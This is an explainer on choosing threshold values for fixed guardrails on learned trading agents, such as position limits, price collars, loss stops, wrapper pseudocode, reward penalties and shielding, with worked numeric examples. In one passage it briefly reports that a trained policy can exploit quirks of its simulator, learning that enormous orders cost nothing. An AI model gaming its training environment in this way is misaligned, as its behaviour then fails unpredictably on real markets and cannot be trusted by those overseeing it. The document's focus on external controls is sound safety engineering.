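# Setting threshold values for hard-coded guardrails on learned trading systems

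## What is a hard-coded guardrail on a learned trading system?

A learned trading system buys and sells in financial markets using a model that its builders fitted to data or trained by trial and error, rather than instructions they wrote out. A hard-coded guardrail is a fixed rule outside that model that blocks, reduces or reverses what the model proposes, such as a maximum price to pay, a maximum number of shares to hold, or a loss at which trading stops. The model cannot change the rule. Each rule takes effect at a threshold, a number that someone has to choose, and choosing it is difficult.

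### Orders, positions and the order book

An order is an instruction to buy or sell, which a trader sends to a venue such as a stock exchange, directly or through a broker. A market order is executed at whatever price is available. A limit order has a limit price, the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will accept, and may never be executed. The orders still waiting to be executed make up the order book.

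Suppose the order book for a share contains bids for 500 shares at $19.98 and offers of 400 at $20.02, 600 at $20.05 and 2,000 at $20.40. A market order to buy 1,500 shares takes all of the two cheapest offers and 500 shares of the most expensive. It costs $30,238, or about $20.16 a share, because the buyer's own order pushes the price up. A limit order to buy 1,500 shares at $20.10 would instead buy 1,000 for $20,038 and leave the order for the other 500 waiting in the book. The trader would then have a long position of 1,000 shares. In a short position, the trader has sold borrowed shares and must return them. The long position's notional value, which is quantity times price, is about $20,000.

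Whether an order for 1,500 shares is large depends on how many shares usually trade. If the average daily volume is 200,000 shares, the order is 0.75% of a day's trading. If someone types two extra zeros, it becomes 150,000 shares, which is three quarters of a day's trading and about $3 million. But size alone doesn't prove that an order is a mistake. The *Final Notice* (2024) on a Citigroup subsidiary from the PRA, the Bank of England's supervisor of banks and large investment firms, describes a genuine 2018 client order for one and a half times a share's average daily volume.

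### What counts as a learned agent

Some learned agents are trained by reinforcement learning. A policy, which maps the state of the market to an action, trades in a simulated market, and an algorithm adjusts it to increase a numerical reward, such as profit after costs. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, associates this method with sequential decisions, such as rebalancing a portfolio or executing a large order in stages.

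In other systems the model only forecasts, and an ordinary formula turns the forecast into a trade. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, built one for prediction markets, where a contract pays $1 if some event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so that a price of 60 cents amounts to a 60% chance. A model supplies a probability *p*, the market supplies a price *q*, and the system stakes this fraction of its account:

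$$\frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{p-q}{1-q}$$

This is a quarter of the Kelly bet, the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run if *p* is right. The stake is reduced because *p* is only an estimate.

A language model can also handle the whole trading process, from reading the news to placing orders through software tools. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six such models $10,000 each in real money, a web search, a notebook and a trading tool, and let them act every 15 to 45 minutes for 57 days. On Kalshi, a prediction-market exchange, each model lost between 16% and 31%.

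### Why the rule has to sit outside

In a conventional program, a reviewer can find the line that buys 100 shares whenever the price drops below $20, and knows what will happen at $19.99. A learned agent's code mostly multiplies and adds numbers that training produced. The same code can run a cautious agent or a reckless one, depending on those numbers, and there may be billions of them. A reviewer can't reliably tell by inspecting them what the agent will do on a day unlike any in its training data, and has to run it to find out.

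Xia and colleagues warn that a policy can exploit quirks of its simulator during training and then fail catastrophically on new data. For instance, if the simulator fills every order at the last price, a policy can learn that enormous orders cost nothing. Language models also produce their output by random sampling, so the same inputs may yield one order now and a different one a minute later. The preprint *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) makes this its central argument for fixed limits.

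A good record gives little protection against a large loss. The best forecaster of the six models in Prediction Arena was a test version of xAI's Grok, which at one point had made correct calls for 17 days and had an account worth $11,554. It traded mostly in weather markets. It also took the largest single loss at settlement of any model, $927.64, which Zhang and colleagues link to its habit of occasionally placing large bets outside weather. One bad bet proves little, but the failure to worry about is a large bet in unfamiliar conditions by a system with a decent record in familiar ones.

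Testing helps, but it covers only conditions that someone has lived through or thought of. The FCA, Britain's markets regulator, examined ten trading firms for its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) and found that some tested against past market crises and others against theoretical ones. A guardrail requires much less foresight. A rule that refuses every order above 5,000 shares works the same whether the order came from a neural network, a language model or a person. This is presumably why *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), from the futures industry's trade association, FIA, applies one set of controls to both old technology and artificial intelligence.

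### The main guardrails

The examples in this table belong to the $20 share above and are only illustrations.

| Guardrail | What it measures | What it does past the threshold | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Gap between an order's limit price and a reference price | Refuses the order | 1% either side of $20.00, so a price ceiling of $20.20 |
| Order limit | Size or notional value of one order | Refuses the order or cuts it down | 5,000 shares |
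| Position limit | Holding, long or short, if all open orders fill | Refuses orders that would take it further | 20,000 shares |
| Loss or drawdown stop | Fall in the account's value, often from its peak | Halts new positions; some versions also close old ones | 5% below the peak |
| Order-rate limit | Messages sent per second | Refuses further messages | 50 a second |
| Kill switch | Usually a person's judgement that something is wrong | Cancels open orders and stops new ones | None of its own |

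The position limit has to count open orders as well as shares already held. An agent with 18,000 shares and unfilled orders for 3,000 more is under the limit now but over it once the orders fill. Which positions the limit groups together also matters. Prediction Arena capped each market separately at 15% of the account, and the Grok model still lost 9% in one session when several related positions settled against it at once. Wang and colleagues' system has an additional cap on all contracts that depend on the same event.

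Drawdown is the peak value minus the current value, divided by the peak. Prediction Arena had no drawdown stop. A 5% stop on the Grok account would have triggered at about $10,977. Without one, the account fell to $9,279 within a week of its peak, a drawdown of nearly 20%. It is hard to tell how much of that loss the stop would have prevented, because a halt on new positions does not close existing ones.

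Order-rate limits need an exception for cancellations so that an agent in trouble can still withdraw its orders, and FIA insists on this exception. Kill switches differ from the other guardrails because a person usually decides when to use them. FIA treats them as a last resort that may be redundant where the other controls are good enough.

### Where the guardrails sit

An order from a learned agent passes through up to four stages on its way to the market. The first is the agent's own wrapper, the software that turns the model's output into an order. Wang and colleagues put five hard limits in the wrapper, where the model's prompt can't change them. In *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, Wang and Saxena (2026) examined 22 language-model systems that can place options orders, some of them from retail brokers, and found that only 10 enforce any limit outside the model before the trade.

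Next, the trading firm can run the same checks on its own gateway, blocking orders that breach a limit before they leave the firm. The FCA saw many firms doing this, mostly with thresholds that varied by type of algorithm and by asset class. The broker that connects the firm to the market can check orders again, against limits based on its review of that customer. Finally, the venue applies one limit per product to everyone.

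Thresholds differ from one place to the next because they protect different things. A firm's order limit reflects how much it is willing to lose, while an exchange's limit is meant to stop an order so large that it distorts the price for everyone else. FIA wants exchanges to avoid setting their limits too tight. A single exchange limit has to suit both a pension fund and a day trader. The duplication of limits is deliberate. FIA's *Recommendations for Risk Controls for Trading Firms* (2010) told firms to build their limits into several independent components, so that a bad order could still be stopped if one check failed. In practice, an order is constrained by the tightest threshold on its route.

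### Hard blocks, soft blocks and penalties

The PRA's notice distinguishes between hard and soft blocks. A hard block stops the order once the threshold is hit, and the individual trader cannot override it. A soft block raises a warning, but the trader may go ahead anyway. This distinction comes from trading desks staffed by people, where a warning at least brings in a second kind of judgement. If a learned agent can answer the warning itself, the warning is just another input to the model that proposed the order, so it doesn't protect against the model's mistakes. A soft block on a learned agent is therefore useful only if the warning goes to a person with time to read it.

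Neither kind of block is the same as a penalty in the agent's reward. A designer who wants a reinforcement-learning agent to stay below a position of *L* shares can train it on

$$\text{reward} = \text{profit} - \lambda \cdot \max(0,\ \text{position} - L)$$

where λ is the charge for each share over the limit. This puts a price on breaking the limit. With λ at 10 cents, an agent that expects to gain 15 cents a share does best by going over. A larger λ makes breaches rarer in training, but once the agent trades live nobody is charging it any more, and all that remains is whatever habit the charge left behind. In strange conditions that habit is as uncertain as the rest of the agent's behaviour. A request for caution in a language model's prompt has much the same standing. These methods may well produce a better agent, and Xia and colleagues treat them as a complement to separate limits. They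 don't replace the limits.

### Two ways for a threshold to be wrong

A guardrail can block a sound order, which is a false block, or let a harmful one through, which is a missed error. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. For example, lowering an order limit blocks more harmful orders but also more sound ones, and a limit that is set too high blocks no orders at all.

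A size limit can't always separate mistakes from sound orders, because some sound orders are larger. The mistyped order described earlier came to 75% of a day's volume and the real client order of 2018 to 150%, so any limit on size as a share of volume that stops the mistake also stops the client. The client order consisted of a purchase and a matching sale, meant to move a holding from one bank to another, and the exchange rejected both sides because each was worth more than €20 million. Staff resubmitted part of the purchase but overlooked the sale until too late. The lone purchase drove up the closing price, and the bank lost $2.7 million when the price fell back. Poor monitoring contributed at least as much to the loss as the limit did, but the case shows that blocking a sound order can cost more than a missed opportunity. The same bank also had a much looser limit of $2 billion on any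 single share within a basket of shares, which it cut to $250 million after a trading error in 2022.

A few thresholds have a natural place. Prediction Arena refuses any trade that the account cannot pay for, and that limit needs no defense because the account balance sets it. Most trading risks have no such cutoff, so there is no obvious reason to choose $250 million over $200 million or $300 million. An order for 5,001 shares moves the price slightly more than an order for 5,000, and the chance that an order is a mistake presumably also rises gradually with its size, so neither risk gives a reason to set the limit at exactly 5,000.

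Evidence on how often existing thresholds go wrong would help. Xia and colleagues want developers to publish the false-positive rate of every trigger, but find that papers on trading agents rarely describe their safety limits in enough detail to reproduce them.

Zhang and colleagues call their 15% cap "a compromise" and worry about a model that correctly gives an event a 90% chance when the market price is 60 cents. Even Wang and colleagues' cautious formula would stake 18.75% of the account on that event. The cap would reduce the bet, which is a false block if the 90% estimate is right. If the estimate is wrong, the cap still lets the model lose 15% of the account on one market. The $927.64 loss was well within the cap. The published reason for choosing 15% is that it is large enough for meaningful positions and small enough to prevent a catastrophe in a single trade, but the same reason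 would justify 10% or 20% equally well.

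## How is an override rule built into a learned agent?

An override rule is usually part of the agent's wrapper, which checks each order the model proposes against the thresholds and forwards the orders that pass. The model may be able to read the thresholds, but it cannot change them.

### One order, from proposal to exchange

Suppose an agent trades one instrument under a position limit of 100 units, long or short. It holds 80 units, and an earlier order to buy 10 more is still in the order book. Its neural network outputs a number between −1 (sell 100 units) and 1 (buy 100 units). The network now outputs 0.5, so the wrapper receives a proposal to buy 50 units.

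That scaling is already a kind of order limit. Srivastava, Aryan and Singh (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading*, set the maximum for their stock-trading agent at its starting cash divided by the highest price, so no output of the network can produce a larger order. But scaling restricts each order and not the holding that builds up over many orders. For that, the wrapper needs a check that uses the current position:

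```
on a proposal (side, quantity, price):
    if kill_switch_on or reference_price is too old:  refuse
    if price is outside the collar:                   refuse

    if side is BUY:   room = limit - position - open_buys
    if side is SELL:  room = limit + position - open_sells

    size = min(quantity, order_limit, max(room, 0))
    if size is 0:  refuse

    add size to open_buys or open_sells
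    send the order; log both quantity and size
```

The position is positive when the agent is long and negative when it is short. Here the room is 100 − 80 − 10 = 10 units, so the wrapper cuts the order from 50 to 10. The order then goes to the firm's gateway, the broker and the exchange, which each have their own thresholds.

The wrapper counts each new order as open before sending it, because a fast agent may propose another order before the exchange replies. When an order fills, the wrapper moves the quantity from open orders to the position in a single step. If the agent asks to cancel an order, the wrapper keeps counting it as open until the exchange confirms the cancellation, since the order can still fill until then.

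### Open orders and exits

If the formula left out the open order, the room would be 20 and the agent could end up with 110 units. The error grows as the agent places orders faster. Suppose it decides every second and its orders take a minute to fill. Each second the wrapper reads a position of 80 and allows another 20 units, so after five seconds the agent is due to hold 190 once its orders fill.

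The check must assume the worst combination of fills, so it should not subtract open sell orders from open buy orders. Suppose the limit is 100 units and the agent's position plus its open buy orders comes to 90. If it also has 30 units on offer, the net figure is 60, which appears to leave room for 40 more. But if the agent orders those 40 and the price falls, all the buy orders may fill and none of the sell orders, leaving it with 130.

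An agent can also exceed its limit without having sent a bad order, for instance if the firm cuts the limit from 150 to 100 while the agent holds 130. A crude check that refuses any order leaving the position above 100 would then refuse a sale of 20 units, because the agent would still hold 110. This can keep the agent over the limit. The formula in the pseudocode avoids this problem by calculating the room to buy and the room to sell separately. With no orders open, the room to buy is zero and the room to sell is 230, enough to sell everything and go 100 units short. After a loss stop, the designer would probably want to reduce the room to sell to 130, so that the agent can close its position but not open a new one in the other direction.

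Other guardrails can also block the exit. With an order limit of 50 units, selling 130 units takes three orders, and a price collar may reject all of them if the market has moved.

### Reject, clip, mask or flatten

Cutting the order to 10 units is only one possible response to a breach.

| Response | What happens to the proposal to buy 50 | Position if all open orders fill |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | The wrapper sends nothing | 90 |
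| Clip | The wrapper buys 10 | 100 |
| Mask | The model chooses again from a list without the larger sizes | 90 to 100 |
| Flatten | The wrapper cancels the open order, sells 80 and stops trading | 0 |

Rejection makes most sense when the order is probably a mistake. If an agent that normally trades 50 units proposes 5,000, something has gone wrong upstream, and clipping would still place an order based on a faulty calculation. Clipping suits a sound proposal that is somewhat too large. A wrapper can clip small excesses and reject huge ones, but this requires choosing a second threshold.

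Clipping gets harder when an agent chooses a whole portfolio. Suppose it proposes to put 50%, 30% and 20% of its money into three assets, and no asset may exceed 40%. Cutting the first to 40% leaves 10% of the money unassigned, and scaling up all three to use that money pushes the first back to 44%. The usual solution is projection, which finds the permitted portfolio closest to the proposal, here 40%, 35% and 25%. The alternative is to give the network a smooth output function that tends to keep the portfolio within the limits. *Breaking the Dimensional Barrier for Constrained Dynamic Portfolio Choice* (2025) compared the two under a ban on short selling, with up to 100 assets. Projection eliminated the violations, while the smooth output functions drifted further from the constraint as the number of assets grew.

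A limit can also begin to act before the agent reaches it. Zhang (2025), in *Tail-Safe Hedging*, built a safety layer for an agent that hedges stock-index options, using a control barrier function, a measure *h* of the distance left before the limit. At each step the layer makes the smallest change to the trade that satisfies

$$h_{t+1} \ge (1-\alpha)\,h_t$$

In the worked example, *h* is 10, counting the open order. With α = 1, the agent may use all 10 units, which is ordinary clipping. With α = 0.5, it may use only 5 now and half of what remains at each later step, so it slows down as it approaches the limit. The layer also records which limit forced each change. Zhang tested it only in synthetic markets and reports no violations whenever the optimizer could find a solution without relaxing a constraint.

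Masking has an advantage over clipping when the agent has alternatives. If the agent would buy 50 shares of one stock but the limit allows only 10, clipping reduces the order to 10, whereas masking lets the agent choose a different stock if that is now the better purchase. Masking requires discrete actions and a training algorithm that accepts the mask.

The normal response to a loss limit is flattening, in which the agent sells its whole position. This is expensive because the market is already falling. It is also dangerous because one bad price in the data feed can make a healthy account appear to have collapsed, and the guardrail would then liquidate it.

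An override that acts before the drawdown limit is breached can avoid some forced selling. *Learning Stock Trading Policies via Barycenter-Based Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks each trade against a pessimistic forecast of the next drawdown. The forecast assumes that each asset will return its recent average minus a multiple of its recent volatility. Suppose the drawdown limit is 5%, the account peaked at $10,000 and it now holds $9,700 of shares. If the pessimistic return is −2.5%, the forecast drawdown is 5.4%, and the agent has to cut its holding to $8,000 to stay within the limit. Because the forecast comes from a rolling window, it permits the largest holdings after a calm month, which increases the loss if a sudden crash follows.

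### What a price collar compares with

A position limit needs only a count of units, but a price collar needs a reference price, which the designer must choose. Common choices are the last trade price, the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer, and the previous day's close.

The last trade price is one that someone paid, but in a thinly traded share it may be hours old. It also moves with the agent's own orders. If an agent keeps buying at the top of a 1% collar, each purchase becomes the new last trade, and ten purchases raise the ceiling by 10.5% even though every order is within the collar.

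The midpoint follows the market even when nobody trades, but it becomes unreliable when one side of the order book empties. Suppose a share has offers at $20.02 and the bids near $20 vanish, leaving the best bid at $10. The midpoint drops to $15.01. A 1% collar around it blocks every purchase at the normal price of about $20 but allows the agent to offer its shares at $15.

Nobody can move the previous close during the day, but it is useless after overnight news. If the share closes at $20 and opens at $17, the collar still runs from $19.80 to $20.20. It blocks a sensible sale at $17, which is a bad time for a false block, and allows a purchase at $20.10, 18% above the market. A small purchase order would do no harm, since the exchange would fill it from offers near $17, but a large one would keep filling at higher prices, up to $20.10.

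So a stale reference produces both false blocks and missed errors, and widening the collar doesn't help much. To accept the sale at $17, the collar would have to be 15% wide on each side, which puts the ceiling at $23. A better fix is to give the reference price a maximum age, as the pseudocode does, and to fall back on a second source from a different data feed when it expires. If the model and the collar both use the same frozen feed, the model proposes a trade at the old price, the collar compares it with the old price, and the order passes.

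Market orders have no price to check, so a wrapper can convert them into limit orders at the edge of the collar.

### What a limit does to training

A designer can add a rule after training or have it in force while the agent learns. Adding it afterwards is simpler and doesn't require retraining, but the agent then runs in situations it has never encountered. Suppose it learned to buy 130 units of one share and sell 130 of a similar one short, to profit from the gap between their prices. A limit of 100 on the first share alone leaves 30 units of the second without a hedge. The limit and the trade may each be sound but together produce a position that the designer never considered and the agent never encountered in training. The lone purchase by the Citigroup subsidiary in 2018 was the same kind of accident.

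If the rule is in force during training, the agent can learn to plan around it, but clipping gives it little information about proposals beyond the limit. If the limit is 10, proposals to buy 50 and 5,000 both become purchases of 10 and receive the same reward. Training adjusts the network's outputs in whatever direction raises the reward, and beyond the limit no small adjustment changes the reward. Yıldız, Chatterji and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Investment Mandates*, encountered this problem with a portfolio agent whose outputs the simulator clipped to the range from 0 to 1. Once the agent had put everything into a single asset, it could get stuck there. They avoided the problem by calculating the adjustments as if there were no clipping.

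Many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward follows from an action. If the log records "buy 50" when the wrapper bought 10, the critic learns to attribute the smaller order's results to the larger one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore advises training the critic on the executed action.

Even an agent that learns well may end up at the limit most of the time. Chaouki, Hardiman and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Deterministic Portfolio Optimization*, used a simplified market in which the best strategy is known. There is a forecast *p* of the next return, a fixed cost per unit traded and a maximum position *M*. The best position is

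$$\text{position} = \begin{cases} M & \text{if } p > q \\ -M & \text{if } p < -q \\ \text{unchanged} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where *q* is the forecast at which trading becomes worth its cost. Starting from either limit, the agent never holds half of *M*. If the designer instead charges for risk in proportion to the square of the position, and trading is free, the best position grows smoothly with the forecast. When the limit is the only thing that discourages risk, it stops being an emergency ceiling and becomes the normal size of the position. Someone who picks 100 units because the firm could survive that on a rare bad day has probably picked the everyday holding.

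A limit can also push risk into quantities that it doesn't measure. A cap of 100 units applies equally to a share that moves 1% a day and one that moves 4%. If the volatile share earns more on average, an agent trained for profit under the cap has an incentive to switch to it. This argument rests on incentives, so experiments measuring the size of the effect in trading agents would be useful. Adding a volatility limit closes this gap but not those that the designers haven't anticipated.

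### Penalties in the reward

One way to restore the missing signal is to clip the order and also charge the agent for having proposed too much. Chaouki and colleagues, who worked mostly at the investment firm Capital Fund Management, tried several versions and found this combination the most reliable. Their charge was

$$10\,\{\tanh[\,10\,(|\text{proposed position}| - 1.25M)\,] + 1\}$$

With *M* = 2, the value used in the experiments, the penalty is almost zero for a proposal right at the limit, 10 for one at 2.5 and nearly 20, the maximum, for one at 3. These penalties are large compared with the best strategy's average reward of 0.901. Without the penalty, half of the 16 agents diverged: their training never settled on a usable strategy. With it, the best agent reached a reward of 0.884. The penalty prevented divergence when rewards had no noise, but some agents still diverged when the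 researchers added realistic noise.

A constant penalty and an exponential one both failed in these tests. Yet Bakshaev (2020), in *Market-making with reinforcement-learning (SAC)*, did train an agent with an exponential penalty in the same year. The agent took on trades from simulated clients and learned how much of the resulting position to hedge. The penalty was

$$\gamma S_0\left(e^{|\text{position}|/L}-1\right)L$$

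where *L* is the position limit, *S*₀ the initial price and γ the severity. With a limit of 100, the part in brackets is 1.23 at a position of 80, 1.72 at 100 and 2.67 at 130. Nothing special happens at 100. The "limit" only sets how fast the charge rises. Bakshaev also restricted the size of each hedge and ended the simulation when the position exceeded a certain multiple of the limit, which may be why the exponential form worked there. Both experiments used simulated prices and now belong to the early history of the subject.

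The designer must also choose the size of the risk penalty in the reward. Srivastava and colleagues weight four reward terms, one of them downside risk, and use a grid search to find combinations of weights that suit different investors. In *PPO-HRAP* by Duong and Huynh (2026), an agent with a fixed penalty on drawdown traded a US stock-index fund in 2020–2022. Its worst drawdown was 9.5%, compared with 34.1% for holding the fund, but it earned only 5.9% over the three years.

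Duong and Huynh's own design replaces part of the agent's decision. The share of the account in the fund is

$$0.4 \times \text{agent's choice} + 0.6 \times \text{a target from fixed rules}$$

where the agent's choice runs from −1 to 1 and the target, which depends on the price trend and on market volatility, runs from −0.8 to 1. Duong and Huynh present this as guidance for the agent, but it works as a hard limit too. In a falling market with crisis-level volatility the target is −0.8, so even if the agent chooses 1 the result is −0.08, and the agent can't be long at all. The method returned 27.6% with a worst drawdown of 18.5% in the main run. Across five repetitions, however, an agent trained purely for profit with a different algorithm had smaller drawdowns on average, at a lower return. It's hard to credit the blending with much risk control on this evidence.

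### Learned compliance and enforced compliance

Yıldız and colleagues give the clearest comparison of teaching an agent a rule and enforcing it. Their agent divides its money among ten funds holding stocks, bonds or commodities. Six rules restrict the mix, and the thresholds depend on whether a statistical model classifies the market as bull, bear or crisis. Stocks, for example, may make up at most 80% of the portfolio in a bull market, 50% in a bear market and 30% in a crisis.

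Their method scores the portfolio on each rule by how far it is inside or outside the threshold. A portfolio at least 2 percentage points inside scores 1, one exactly at the threshold scores about 0.68, and one 5 points outside scores about 0.10. Multiplying the scores for all six rules gives an approximate probability of compliance. Training uses the gradient of this formula with respect to the network's outputs to raise that probability, so the agent doesn't have to discover the rules through its rewards. The researchers trained each version five times on data up to 2020 and tested it on data from 2021 to May 2026 without enforcing the rules.

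| Strategy | Days in breach | Crisis days in breach | Total return | Worst drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for profit only | 96.2% | 100% | 115.7% | 32.2% |
| Penalty in the reward | 33.4% | 56.5% | 58.7% | 22.9% |
| Rules in the training objective | 4.8% | 25.2% | 39.8% | 25.4% |
| Simple allocation, corrected by a fixed rule | 0% | 0% | 58.1% | 21.1% |

The new method is much better than a reward penalty at teaching the rules, but it still fails on about a quarter of the crisis days, when the rules presumably matter most. More pressure doesn't help. As the researchers raised the weight on compliance, breaches fell steeply at first and then levelled off at around 5%. The last row should also give designers pause. An equal split among the funds, moved into the permitted range by a few lines of ordinary code, never broke a rule and earned more than the agent that had learned them.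 (The tests left out transaction costs.)

Yıldız and colleagues regard runtime enforcement as "non-negotiable" in production. They argue that an agent which already follows the rules 95% of the time needs less correction, so its trades stay closer to what it planned. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by running the agents with an enforcement layer.

They did find an odd failure when the permitted ranges for the different markets overlap. The agent settles on one portfolio that every range permits and mostly stops reacting to the market's condition. With the most overlapping rules, breaches fell to zero but the agent kept only 7% of its earlier reallocation between conditions, so a lack of breaches doesn't show that a rule is working as its author intended.

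*Conformal Risk Certificates for Portfolio Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Zarei, MohammadpourAzari and Habibi, 2026) combines a penalty during training with enforcement afterwards. A language model scores the danger to nine sectors of the US stock market from the day's news, but does not choose the trades. A formula uses these scores and past returns to estimate the worst plausible loss on the portfolio that the trading agent proposes. If the estimate is within a budget, the order goes ahead unchanged. If not, a gate replaces the proposal with the nearest portfolio whose estimated loss is within the budget.

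In tests on 2019–2023, the agent alone earned 12.7% a year and exceeded the budget on 4% of days. With the gate, it earned 11.7% and never exceeded the budget. Running the correction every day reduced the return to 10.9%, which Zarei and colleagues attribute partly to needless changes to proposals that were already within budget. This favors a rule that acts only when there is a breach, although the difference in average return between the gated agent and the agent alone was not statistically significant.

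The zero failures should be interpreted with care, because the gate and the scoring use the same formula, so a gated portfolio passes almost by construction. An equal split among the nine sectors also passed every day, yet it had a drawdown of 37%. The budget also depends on the previous day's portfolio. It is never less than 1.03 times that portfolio's estimated loss, so with unchanged news the agent could raise its risk by 3% a day and double it in 24 days, much as a buyer can raise a last-trade collar through successive trades. When no portfolio satisfies all the constraints, the system loosens them in steps, up to twice the budget, before it switches to a defensive portfolio.

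The gate changed 78% of the agent's proposals in 2020, during the pandemic, and 1.6% in 2023. It therefore largely determined the 2020 portfolio, and a risk manager who tested only the model would have learned little about what the whole system would do.

Zarei and colleagues also tried looser thresholds, but counted breaches against the strictest one in every case. The middle threshold intervened on 15% of proposals and left breaches on 3.7% of days, compared with 3.3% for the loosest, which never intervened. Regular intervention at the middle threshold therefore didn't reduce breaches, which suggests that a moderate threshold isn't necessarily a sensible compromise.

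### Shielding

Position limits and price collars restrict what an agent does now. Shielding, a method from formal verification, restricts what is likely to happen next. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe how it works. The designer supplies a simplified model of the environment, a definition of an unsafe state, a time horizon and a threshold δ. For every action *a* in every state *s*, a program calculates

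$$\text{risk}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\cdot p_{\min}(s')$$

Here *P* is the probability that the action leads to state *s′*, and *p*<sub>min</sub> is the probability of reaching an unsafe state from *s′* if the agent then behaves as safely as possible. The shield permits the action if its risk is at most δ. It can mask forbidden actions before the agent chooses, or replace a forbidden choice with a safe one afterwards.

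In the trading example, the unsafe state might be a drawdown of more than 5% within the next 15 decisions. Suppose the probability of reaching it is 2% for holding 80 units, 4% for buying 10 more, 6% for buying 20 and 15% for buying 50. If the permitted probability of harm, δ, is 5%, the agent may hold or buy 10. If δ is 10%, it may also buy 20. δ is itself a threshold, and choosing 5% requires as much justification as choosing 100 units did.

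The shield's 5% limit also doesn't guarantee that the total risk stays below 5%. In a falling market, every action, including selling, may carry a risk above 5%, and the shield then chooses the least risky one. The risk calculation assumes that the agent behaves safely after the current step, but the agent can take another 5% risk at the next step. If 20 decisions each carried an independent 5% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 64%.

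Pranger and Könighofer demonstrate their software in small grid worlds whose rules are fully known. Nobody has such a model of a financial market, so a trading shield would have to estimate the probabilities from data. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this in other settings, updating the shield as new data arrive, but has to balance safety against the exploration that produces the data. A strict shield can lose its advantage if what it has learned is wrong. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a hard shield with a softer one that only made risky actions less likely. The two performed similarly in most tests, but in a simulated running task, where prediction errors were larger, the hard shield increased unsafe behavior.

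Anyone can check a limit of 100 units by counting. A 5% limit on the chance of a serious loss is closer to what a trading firm cares about, but if the estimated chance is too low, the shield can pass harmful orders and log them as below the threshold.

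## Can the threshold be calculated from data?

A firm can partly calculate a threshold from an agent's past orders, from trading volume or from past price moves, but each formula contains another number that someone has to choose.

A hypothetical stock trades at $50, with an average daily volume of 1,000,000 shares and a daily volatility (the standard deviation of its daily returns) of 2%. Four common methods each give a different threshold for it. A fifth, extreme value theory, estimates events rarer than any in the data.

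### Past orders

The 99.9th percentile of an agent's past orders is the size that only one order in 1,000 exceeds. Multiplying it by a safety factor *k* gives an order limit:

$$\text{order limit} = k \cdot Q_{99.9\%}$$

If the 99.9th percentile is 12,000 shares and the factor is 2, the limit is 24,000 shares.

If the limit were set at the 99.9th percentile of order size, an agent that sends 500 orders a day would have one falsely blocked every two days on average, even if all its orders were sound. Doubling the limit makes false blocks rarer, by an amount that depends on how quickly the chance of an order falls as its size grows. If the chance of exceeding a size falls with the square of that size, doubling the limit leaves one false block in 4,000 orders, or one every eight days. If it falls with the fourth power, there is one in 16,000, or one every 32 days. It is often impossible to tell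 from an order log which is right, because a log of 5,000 orders has only five above the 99.9th percentile.

This method detects unusual orders, so it is good at catching malfunctions, but it doesn't measure harm. An order for 30,000 shares would breach the limit even if the market could easily absorb it, and an agent that has always traded recklessly would get a high limit.

### Trading volume and market impact

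An agent with no history can have a limit based on the market's volume instead:

$$\text{order limit} = f \cdot \text{average daily volume}$$

With *f* = 5%, the limit is 50,000 shares. US stock exchanges are open 390 minutes a day, so this is about 20 minutes of ordinary trading in the stock. An agent that spreads the order over an afternoon would move the price much less than one that sends a single market order, but the formula gives both the same limit.

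A cap on market impact, the price change that an order causes, is closer to the actual harm. Researchers have found in many markets that impact grows roughly with the square root of the order's size:

$$\text{impact} \approx \sigma\sqrt{\frac{Q}{V}}$$

Here σ is the daily volatility, *Q* the size of the order and *V* the daily volume. For a maximum impact *I*, this gives

$$\text{order limit} = V\left(\frac{I}{\sigma}\right)^2$$

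A cap of 0.5% allows 1,000,000 × (0.5/2)² = 62,500 shares. If the impact follows the same curve while the order fills, the average share costs about 17 cents extra, or $10,400 in total. The firm can weigh this cost against the expected profit.

The limit varies with the square of the cap, so halving the cap to 0.25% cuts the limit to 15,625 shares, and doubling it to 1% raises the limit to 250,000. The law also has a constant multiplier, which is near 1 but varies between markets. If the multiplier for this stock is 1.5, the correct limit for a 0.5% cap is about 27,800 shares.

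The square-root law describes large orders that traders execute in pieces over hours or days. It may badly underestimate the effect of 62,500 shares arriving at once. The law also applies to the total size of the pieces, so a wrapper that checks each order separately would pass twenty orders of 10,000 shares, whose combined impact is about 0.9%. To enforce the cap, the wrapper has to add up recent orders in the same direction.

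### A loss budget

The three formulas above give order limits. A loss budget gives a position limit:

$$\text{position limit} = \frac{\text{tolerated loss}}{\text{price} \times \text{stressed price move}}$$

If the firm can tolerate losing $250,000 on this $50 stock in a 20% fall, the agent may hold up to $250,000 / ($50 × 20%) = 25,000 shares.

| Method | Threshold | Type | What someone must choose | Result of another plausible choice |
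|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past orders | 24,000 shares | Order limit | 99.9th percentile, factor of 2 | 36,000 with a factor of 3 |
| Share of volume | 50,000 shares | Order limit | 5% | 10,000 with 1% |
| Impact cap | 62,500 shares | Order limit | 0.5% | 15,625 with 0.25% |
| Loss budget | 25,000 shares | Position limit | $250,000 loss, 20% fall | 16,667 with a 30% fall |

The last column shows how little the arithmetic does to settle the threshold. Still, some of these inputs are easier to discuss than the threshold itself. A finance director may have no opinion on a threshold of 25,000 shares but will probably have one on losing $250,000. But nobody has a similar reason to prefer the 99.9th percentile to the 99.5th.

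A position limit of 25,000 shares also caps the size of any order at 50,000, which takes the agent from fully long to fully short. An order limit based on 5% of volume or on the 0.5% impact cap would therefore never block anything. The limit of 24,000 would block a few orders, but it would still let the agent go from no position to almost the maximum in one trade.

### Extreme value theory

The 20% price fall used in the loss budget was an assumption. A firm might prefer to estimate the fall that happens on one day in 10,000, or about once in 40 years, but ten years of prices contain only about 2,500 days.

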